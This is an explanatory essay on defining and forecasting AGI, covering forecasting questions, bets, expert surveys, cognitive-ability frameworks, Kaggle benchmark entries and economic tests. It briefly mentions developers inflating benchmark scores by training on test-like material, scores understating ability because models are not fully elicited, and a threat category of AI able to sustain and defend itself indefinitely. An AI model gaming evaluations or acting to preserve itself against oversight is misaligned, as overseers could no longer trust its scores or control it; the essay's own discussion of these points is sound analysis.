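Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a post from that February in which Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four weak conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game. But he credited each to a different model: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 for the SAT.

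The tally is also generous. GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande in OpenAI's own 2020 tests, well short of 90%. GPT-4.5 fooled most of its judges in a 2025 experiment, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail.

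Later models are far stronger, and any of the leading ones might meet the three conditions alone. But the question closes only if somebody runs the tests or a developer vouches for the result, and nobody has much reason to do either. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, the year before the question opened, and no program ever won its silver medal. Laboratories prefer to report harder benchmarks than Winogrande. *Montezuma's Revenge* was popular with researchers around 2018, when an OpenAI program periodically reached all 24 rooms, but that program learned from more than a billion frames of play, while the rule's 100 hours amount to about 22 million frames at 60 a second.

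Meanwhile a language model has won a much harder game, NetHack, a dungeon game where levels are randomly generated and death is permanent. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra completed it on 21 September 2026. The model took 37,140 turns and won on its third attempt. In January Kenny had been building a harness by hand and watching models struggle, but by September the model wrote its own harness, and Kenny didn't read the code. The win doesn't count towards the Metaculus question, because NetHack is a different game, the model played through a text terminal, and it could consult the game's source code.

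An unresolved question shows only that nobody has produced an accepted demonstration. A system may be able to pass without anyone having tested it. Some traders allow for this. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against AGI because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. The bet was sensible, but it is weak evidence of how capable AI would be by the end of 2025. A government that used the weak question as a planning threshold might not notice that a system could meet it, because nobody had run the tests. It could avoid this cheaply by paying somebody to run the four tests every few months.

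### How the forecasts have moved

The table gives the median forecasts, with a range in brackets where available. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before the range and a quarter after it.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 – Mar 2032) | 31 Jul 2032 |
| Early 2025 | | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
| Mid-2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | |
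| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

The weak forecast has hardly moved. Metaculus showed October 2027 in about 2024, May 2027 in mid-2025 and September 2027 most recently, so the expected wait has fallen from around three years to ten months. The lower end of the latest range, 23 September 2026, was already a month in the past on the day of the forecast. Forecasters therefore gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared and that Metaculus would backdate the answer.

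The general forecast has swung back and forth. Another reading from about 2024, on Metaculus, was November 2031. In less than two years, the median then moved earlier to April 2030, later to June 2033 and earlier again to November 2030. A planner who had tied a budget to the median would have rewritten the budget twice. The ranges are a better guide, and the latest one still runs from 2028 to 2036.

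Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The median forecast fell from 42 months in about 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 28 in October 2026. The drop may mean that forecasters expect faster progress, but it could also mean that they expect the weak criteria to be met later. The interval begins only when a system meets those criteria, so if an Atari game requirement delays that date, the interval gets shorter even though superintelligence is no closer.

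Critics have long complained that readers, and perhaps many forecasters, go by the question's headline rather than its criteria. The headline refers to the first general AI, and few people who repeat the date mention criteria such as building a model Ferrari. Some forecasts on Metaculus suggest that its users also have something bigger in mind. The median forecast from 28 users was that 39.7% of the US population would be in work five years after AGI, compared with around 60% today. Such a fall would be plausible if AI took over much of the economy, but surprising if a system could only chat for two hours, pass some exams and build a model car. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the odds that the general question sets too low a bar stood at 76%, though only a handful of people had traded.

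Some predictions about AGI don't define it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, made nine predictions for the following year, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that it came without a definition. The report has a better record of accountability than most, since it grades its own predictions every year. It scored its previous ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. It also requires a prediction with several conditions to satisfy all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, so Benaich will have to decide what AGI meant after seeing what happened.

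### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who disagreed about the pace of AI, set out the terms of a bet. Marcus is a scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

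Four of the tasks are things they would expect of an ordinary adult:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write an accurate short biography or obituary
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours

Two require professional skill: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-standard book, writing an Oscar-standard screenplay, making a Nobel-standard scientific discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After mathematicians discussed the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries. The AI must translate the proofs in all 20 correctly.

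A test that requires eight of ten tasks is much easier to pass than one that requires all ten. If AI had an independent 80% chance of completing each task, it would complete all ten 11% of the time and at least eight 68% of the time. The lower threshold suits systems with uneven abilities because they can fail one or two tasks and still pass.

Marcus and Brundage also avoided the problem that keeps the Metaculus question open. The judges, whom both must agree on, decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. The suggested figure is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems are not. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. This discretion makes the outcome harder to predict, which both sides accepted in return for a result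 that follows the spirit of the bet.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. An AI that can't handle physical objects could therefore win the bet for Brundage. They say that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, which is a more careful claim than saying they would amount to AGI.

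One reader objected that hardly any human can write a Pulitzer-standard book or make a Nobel-standard discovery, so those tasks test for something beyond AGI. The scoring supports this objection, even though AI can fail two of the ten tasks and still pass. The ordinary and professional tasks total six and the mathematical translation makes seven, so Brundage needs at least one of the book, the screenplay or the discovery to win.

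The discovery may be the most likely of the three. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, and that OpenAI had published it on 8 September. Brundage could offer this to the judges. Marcus could answer that a theorem, however hard, is not a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery, and the rules don't settle the question. The NetHack win is weaker evidence for the video-game task, because NetHack is decades old and players have documented it exhaustively.

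Brundage's ten-to-one odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet, where staking $20,000 to win $2,000 makes sense only for somebody at least 91% sure of winning. Both men promised to donate their full stakes whatever happened, so the winner gains only the right to choose where the money goes. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is of little use now, after nearly two years of rapid progress. The deadline is still a year away, and the judges' deliberations could delay the result until 2028.

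### Two wordings, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will outdo people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The paper first appeared in January 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025.

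"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of its central question. One group of 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", defined as when "all occupations are fully automatable", again meaning better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both groups were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

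The answers are hard to reconcile because full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation, such as a surgeon's work of examining patients, operating and writing notes. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the gap arose because the groups held different views, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

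Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention some differences between the questions. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Despite the instructions, some people may also have thought of an occupation as including trust and responsibility as well as tasks.

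In another experiment in the survey, respondents forecast the same event, and only the form of the answer differed. Some named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

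The researchers' calculations add further uncertainty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates such as 2116, which was 93 years away. Respondents given set periods were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead, so for them the date depends on how the curve continues past that point.

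The survey is still useful for detecting changes in opinion, because its questions stayed almost identical from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The choice of wording also makes much less difference to estimates of early arrival. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. A planner who has to be ready for an early arrival needs these 10% dates more than the medians.

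Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, which is respectable for a survey of this kind. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, compared response rates across groups and found one notable bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machine intelligence sooner and were less likely to reply, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace nonetheless calls the forecasts rough estimates. They are also three years old, and as of October 2025 AI Impacts had not released the results of its next survey, from 2024.

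### Newer panels and their definitions

The most detailed recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 round. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with people's performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

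This definition specifies much that others leave open, including the comparison class and the price. It still covers every occupation, so a shortfall in just one could delay AGI's arrival. A system that its developer kept in the laboratory wouldn't count, however capable. For the purposes of the question, AGI exists when more than half the panel's members agree that it does. The institute's account of the standard is inconsistent, because in a footnote it paraphrases the 90th percentile as "top human performance", which is much stricter.

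The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if it did, expected this in 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Both dates assume that the panel does recognise AGI before 2100, a condition that can easily be left out of a headline. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of recognition by 2050, rising to 50% some time in the late 2050s.

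An earlier LEAP question shows how a forecast of a panel's votes can be mistaken for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that each scenario best matched events. Its report then presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. But a forecaster who was sure that progress would be borderline and that the panel would split 70 to 30 in favour of "moderate" would answer 30% for "rapid" while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) also objected that the "slow" scenario already described something close to AGI, which left no good option for anyone expecting less. The institute corrected its wording about the percentages, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

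Forecasters also use the same name for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey in which the median forecaster expected "human-level machine intelligence" in 2030. This term has the same abbreviation, HLMI, as the one in the AI Impacts survey, but it covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require robots. It also sets no condition on cost. People who chose to enter a forecasting exercise about AI may also expect faster progress than researchers in general.

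| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, survey on progress in 2025 | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, general AI, October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | A panel majority agrees that AI beats top-tenth professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
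| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Differences in definition can't explain the whole spread, and who answers clearly matters too. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as people, so it should be easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition. Yet LEAP's experts, surveyed two and a half years after those in the AI Impacts survey, gave a later date.

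Recent events give some reason to doubt the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues report that when LEAP asked in 2025 about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30% or lower. AI solved one the following year. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The panel's median forecasts were between three and four hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

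People who forecast such questions well may not forecast AGI itself well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 had predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether those scores mean AGI is any closer.

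## AGI as matching human mental abilities

In a forecasting question, AGI's arrival depends on a handful of tasks, so one odd task can determine the arrival date. Psychologists assess people by testing many kinds of mental ability and reporting the results for each. Two research groups have adapted this method to AI, hoping to make "human-level" measurable.

One of the groups, at Google DeepMind, was following up the company's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, which sorted AI systems on a grid by how well they performed and whether they were narrow or general. A "competent" system did at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reached the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beat everybody. The paper classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", meaning roughly as good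 as an unskilled person. The grid gave researchers a shared vocabulary but no set of tests, so they could still argue about where a system belonged.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and supplies tests for this. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the sceptic who made the bet with Miles Brundage, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests.

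Psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of mental abilities by giving large numbers of people many short tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. Someone with a large vocabulary usually also knows a lot of history, but may be only average at mentally rotating shapes. A statistical method called factor analysis groups the tests by these correlations. CHC theory, which is based on about a century of such studies, has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this structure.

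Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the theory and made each worth 10 points. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
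| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Say whether two sequences of notes are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
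| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into smaller items with their own rules. Common sense is worth two points, with no partial credit. To earn them, a system must exceed 85% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, without searching the internet. In science, a system earns one point for a top grade in one Advanced Placement subject (American school exams at university level) and two points for top grades in two or more. Deeper knowledge, such as a chemist's, would earn no extra points. A score of four out of six on the essay section of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, is enough for all three writing points.

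The limits are deliberate, because the score compares AI with one educated person, not with the best specialist in every field. The limits also keep the score from reflecting some of the most striking progress in AI. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so an AI system would not have earned another point for solving the Navier–Stokes problem a year later.

About a third of the 30-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from sight and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 in the comparison lacked. Mathematics and reasoning contributed another 13 points. Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories or for avoiding invented facts.

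The memory result reflects the fact that training sets a model's parameters, which normally stay fixed after release however many conversations the model has. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He put AGI five to eight years away and listed learning from experience among the abilities that models still lacked.

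The 57% score is out of date as a measure of AI in late 2026. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of models had followed. Anyone can produce a newer figure, because the framework is a list of tasks to grade by hand rather than a fixed automatic test. Two graders may disagree, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that graders publish their estimates and let others decide whether they are reasonable. That's fine for a research debate, but a government that attaches duties to the score would need to name the grader.

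### Averages and minimums

A system that scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and zero in the tenth averages 90%. It would still fail a rule that requires a minimum score in every domain, even if that minimum were only 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case, writing that a system with an overall score of 90% but no long-term memory would be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

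A planner who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to combine the ten scores. Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A very low score reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average, but the other scores still count.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
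| Nine domains at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| All ten domains at 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. This comparison supports judging a system by its weakest domain, but their score is a plain average. The two rules agree at 100%, since a system can only reach that average with full marks in every domain. If the threshold is lowered to 90% or 95%, a system can meet it on average while falling short in some domains.

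The authors admit that equal weights are not the only reasonable choice, but doubling the weight of any single domain would move GPT-5's total only to between 52% and 61%. Whether a zero in one domain disqualifies a system matters far more than the choice of weights.

Minimum rules have a drawback too, because each domain is another chance for a measurement error to fail a system that is good enough. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. Planners who use a minimum should allow retests.

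### DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten headings, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these faculties. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed, to which Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points, separately.

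An evaluator first gives the system a broad set of tasks. Each task should isolate one ability, and the set should vary in difficulty and format so that a quirk of one format doesn't distort the result. The protocol also calls for secret questions, an outside auditor, and a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's result for each ability is the percentage of people it outperforms.

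The human sample is the main advance on *A Definition of AGI*, which Burnell and colleagues criticize, along with other earlier efforts, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in every area tested, and that a college degree would not be enough to reach it. Many graduates, for example, have forgotten calculus and would lose points. GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it outperformed 57% of adults or that it was 57% as able as an adult.

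Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical systems. One that scores below the human median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anybody in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before concluding more, because no sample captures the full range of human ability. They do not specify which of these systems would count as AGI. They do treat falling behind people in any one faculty as proof that a system lacks human generality, so their framework sets a minimum requirement.

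### How many people are above average at everything

"Above the median in all ten" sounds like a description of an ordinary person, but very few people would meet it. Half of people beat the median in any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, the share who beat it in all ten would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about one person in a thousand.

Real abilities are correlated, which raises the share of people who beat the median on all ten. Suppose each of a person's ten scores is the sum of a general part G, shared by all ten, and a specific part S that differs for each. If all these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for broad mental abilities. A person beats every median when G + S is above zero for all ten, which happens when −G is smaller than every one of the ten S values. −G and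 the ten S values are eleven independent draws from the same curve, so the chance that −G is the smallest is 1/11, or about 9%.

So even with substantial correlation, ten people in eleven would fall below the median in at least one of the ten abilities. On the same assumptions, only about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten, so a sample of several thousand adults would probably include none.

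This makes the rule a late threshold, though not a wrong one. A system that met it would already be more consistently able than nearly all the people it might replace. A planner who wants the level of a typical person could instead ask how low a typical person's weakest faculty is. That faculty is at about the 7th percentile if abilities are independent, and at about the 14th if they have a correlation of 0.5. A system that stays above the 14th percentile in everything and far exceeds the median in most things has a profile at least as even as a typical adult's.

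### What the public contest produced

These profiles require tests, and Burnell and colleagues found that existing tests leave large gaps. Researchers have good benchmarks for problem solving, knowledge of the world and parts of perception, but far fewer for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the best tests are also public, so their questions may end up in training data.

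To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, to build tests of those four faculties and executive functions. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, including four grand prizes of $25,000.

One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at Eros GenAI. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), it checks whether a model that expresses doubt then acts on it, for example by declining to answer. The researchers tested eight models on questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. A model can accurately report that it is unsure and still go ahead with its answer, which is the more dangerous failing if nobody is checking its work.

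*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a post by a winner of one of the smaller prizes, describes a way to measure a model's confidence by letting it bet instead of asking how sure it is. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4, and the model may abstain. To maximise its winnings, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure, so its choices reveal how confident it is.

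That entrant eventually built a different test, Turn Bench, which uses simple strategy games to test executive functions. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. In another game, a Qwen model found the best match-up on its third turn but spent about the next ten turns rechecking worse ones, until the rules reversed. Both are small models, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest systems. All five people who tried the games found them trivial, but five people are too few to be a representative sample of adults.

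*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a third entry, in which models assign employees to shifts. Standard scheduling software can compute the best possible answer, so the entrant scored each model from 0 to 100 against it. As the number of slots rose from 105 to 3,360, the average score across models fell from 81.5 to 28.6, and the score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. This measures the problem size at which a model's planning fails, but it doesn't show that the models are below the human level, because few people could fill 3,360 slots well by hand and most would use the scheduling software.

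*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, relays accusations from an online forum that an AI wrote another of the contest's grand-prize entries. The piece doesn't confirm this, and an AI-written test could still be good, but the accusations are a reason to insist on the outside audit that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it has 544 simple, everyday prompts and checks whether a model answers correctly every time instead of once. A model that gets a question right on 90% of attempts will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time. The company is also offering $50,000 to people who find more tasks that leading models fail. So in late 2026 its researchers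 still expected to find easy questions that the best systems could not answer reliably.

### Whether tests built for people suit machines

A test for people usually samples a wider ability. A psychologist asks a child to repeat a list of digits because children who do well at this also tend to do well at other things that need working memory. That inference rests on correlations found in people, and a machine need not share them. GPT-5, for example, could solve any calculus problem but couldn't remember an address until the evening, a profile that would worry a neurologist if a person had it.

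Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by testing each narrow ability separately and inferring as little as possible from one to another. They also cite studies in which the capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in training, so machine abilities rise together to some extent. But a study of how existing abilities vary across models can't reveal much about an ability that all the models lack.

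The choice of headings is a related weakness. Two careful groups chose different sets of ten abilities, which they probably wouldn't have done if minds naturally had the same ten parts. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate domains for mathematics and speed, and place social skills inside other domains, while Burnell and colleagues give social cognition and attention separate headings. A model that was very bad at understanding people would lose a few points under the first scheme and fail a whole faculty under the second.

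Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think that some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. Some machines can already perceive the world through laser ranging, for example. They call their list a starting point, and they want to measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* goes further and doubts that language models have "cognitive abilities" at all, though it grants that they behave in ways we would credit to such abilities in a person. Behaviour is enough for planning, so a planner can accept the tests as a checklist of things people can do while rejecting the idea that they describe the structure of a machine's mind.

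### Training on the test, and trying less than hard

Most of the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* are public or closely resemble public ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes inflate their results by training on very similar material. They advise evaluators to reword the questions or write similar new ones, and to treat a good score on any one dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient. Private questions, as in DeepMind's framework, give better protection, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them.

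Neither method fully solves the problem. If a program generates endless new scheduling problems, a developer can't train a model on the answers but can still train it on thousands of similar problems. The model would then be good at scheduling, but its score would no longer be much evidence of how well it plans in general. Designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Hendrycks and colleagues count under on-the-spot reasoning, try to address this by testing how well a system learns unfamiliar rules.

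A score can also understate a model's ability. Turn Bench questions whether models were performing at their best, since their performance can change with the wording of the prompt. On this view, a score depends on both the system's abilities and how well the evaluator elicits them. A safety agency should therefore test with several prompts and treat a poor result as weaker evidence than a good one.

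### Memory inside the model or beside it

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. disagree most clearly about tools. A model that stores nothing can still work with a long history if its harness keeps notes and feeds them back in, or if it can search a database. Hendrycks et al. call such arrangements "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness and creates a brittle illusion of general ability. They argue that putting everything into the model's working memory is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer real learning, perhaps through a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

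Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the model and its harness together because companies often don't disclose what is inside a product, its parts may be impossible to separate, and a score for the bare model wouldn't describe what customers use. They accept that this makes some of the tests less clear. For example, if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. They propose deciding case by case which tools to allow, and giving the people in the sample the same ones.

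For a planner, Burnell and colleagues have the stronger argument. An employer doesn't care whether an AI bookkeeper stores last month's instructions in its parameters or in a file, as long as it follows them. The claim that notes and searches break down over weeks is different, because it predicts what a system will fail to do. An evaluator can test it by giving a complete system a month of work, correcting it along the way, and checking whether it keeps following the corrections. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours suggest that such arrangements can work for several days, at least for a large team, although it's possible that no single agent remembered anything for that long.

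A planner who adopts the whole-system rule has to record the harness with the score, because an update to the note-keeping software could raise a system's memory score from zero to full marks without any change to the model. Two agencies testing the same model with different harnesses could reach opposite conclusions.

### From a mental profile to effects in the world

Employers use mental tests because decades of research link people's scores to how well they do at work. *Designing Games for LLMs* points out that little comparable evidence exists for language models, and that the link weakens the less a test resembles the job. Burnell and colleagues agree that this research still needs to be done. They have good theoretical reasons to expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, or that one with poor social understanding will handle people badly, but they present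 these as hypotheses.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a forecast of automation. They deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could reach 100% without being able to do the job of a plumber or a tax lawyer. A system with a much lower score could also have large effects. They list several other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can attack power grids and financial systems, AI that can sustain and defend itself indefinitely, and AI that can carry out all of AI research without people. These systems wouldn't need some of the abilities the score covers, such as judging musical notes or recalling a shopping list, so an agency worried about any of them needs a separate test for it.

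Burnell and colleagues likewise treat a profile of a system's mental abilities as a complement to trying the system on its intended work. The profile can help explain why the system failed at a task, while the trial is better evidence of whether to deploy it and what the economic effects might be.

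## AGI as doing paid work and changing the economy

Economic definitions of AGI start from whether an AI system can do a job, which is mostly what an employer choosing between the system and a person wants to know. Some, such as the OpenAI charter's "most economically valuable work", require only that AI can do the work employers pay for. Others, such as Satya Nadella's benchmark of 10% annual economic growth, require AI's effect to show up in statistics on output or jobs.

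In late 2026 these two approaches give very different results. On some assignments that take a professional a full day, experts prefer the AI's work to the professional's. Yet, as the economist Luis Garicano points out in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, the American unemployment rate is 4.1%, only half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

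OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval*, is the closest thing to a test of the charter's definition. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. Within each sector, they considered only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, were digital, and chose those with the largest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

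Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list, following the World Health Organization's standards. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. A second expert from the same occupation spends over an hour ranking the AI's work against the professional's, without labels showing which is which. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

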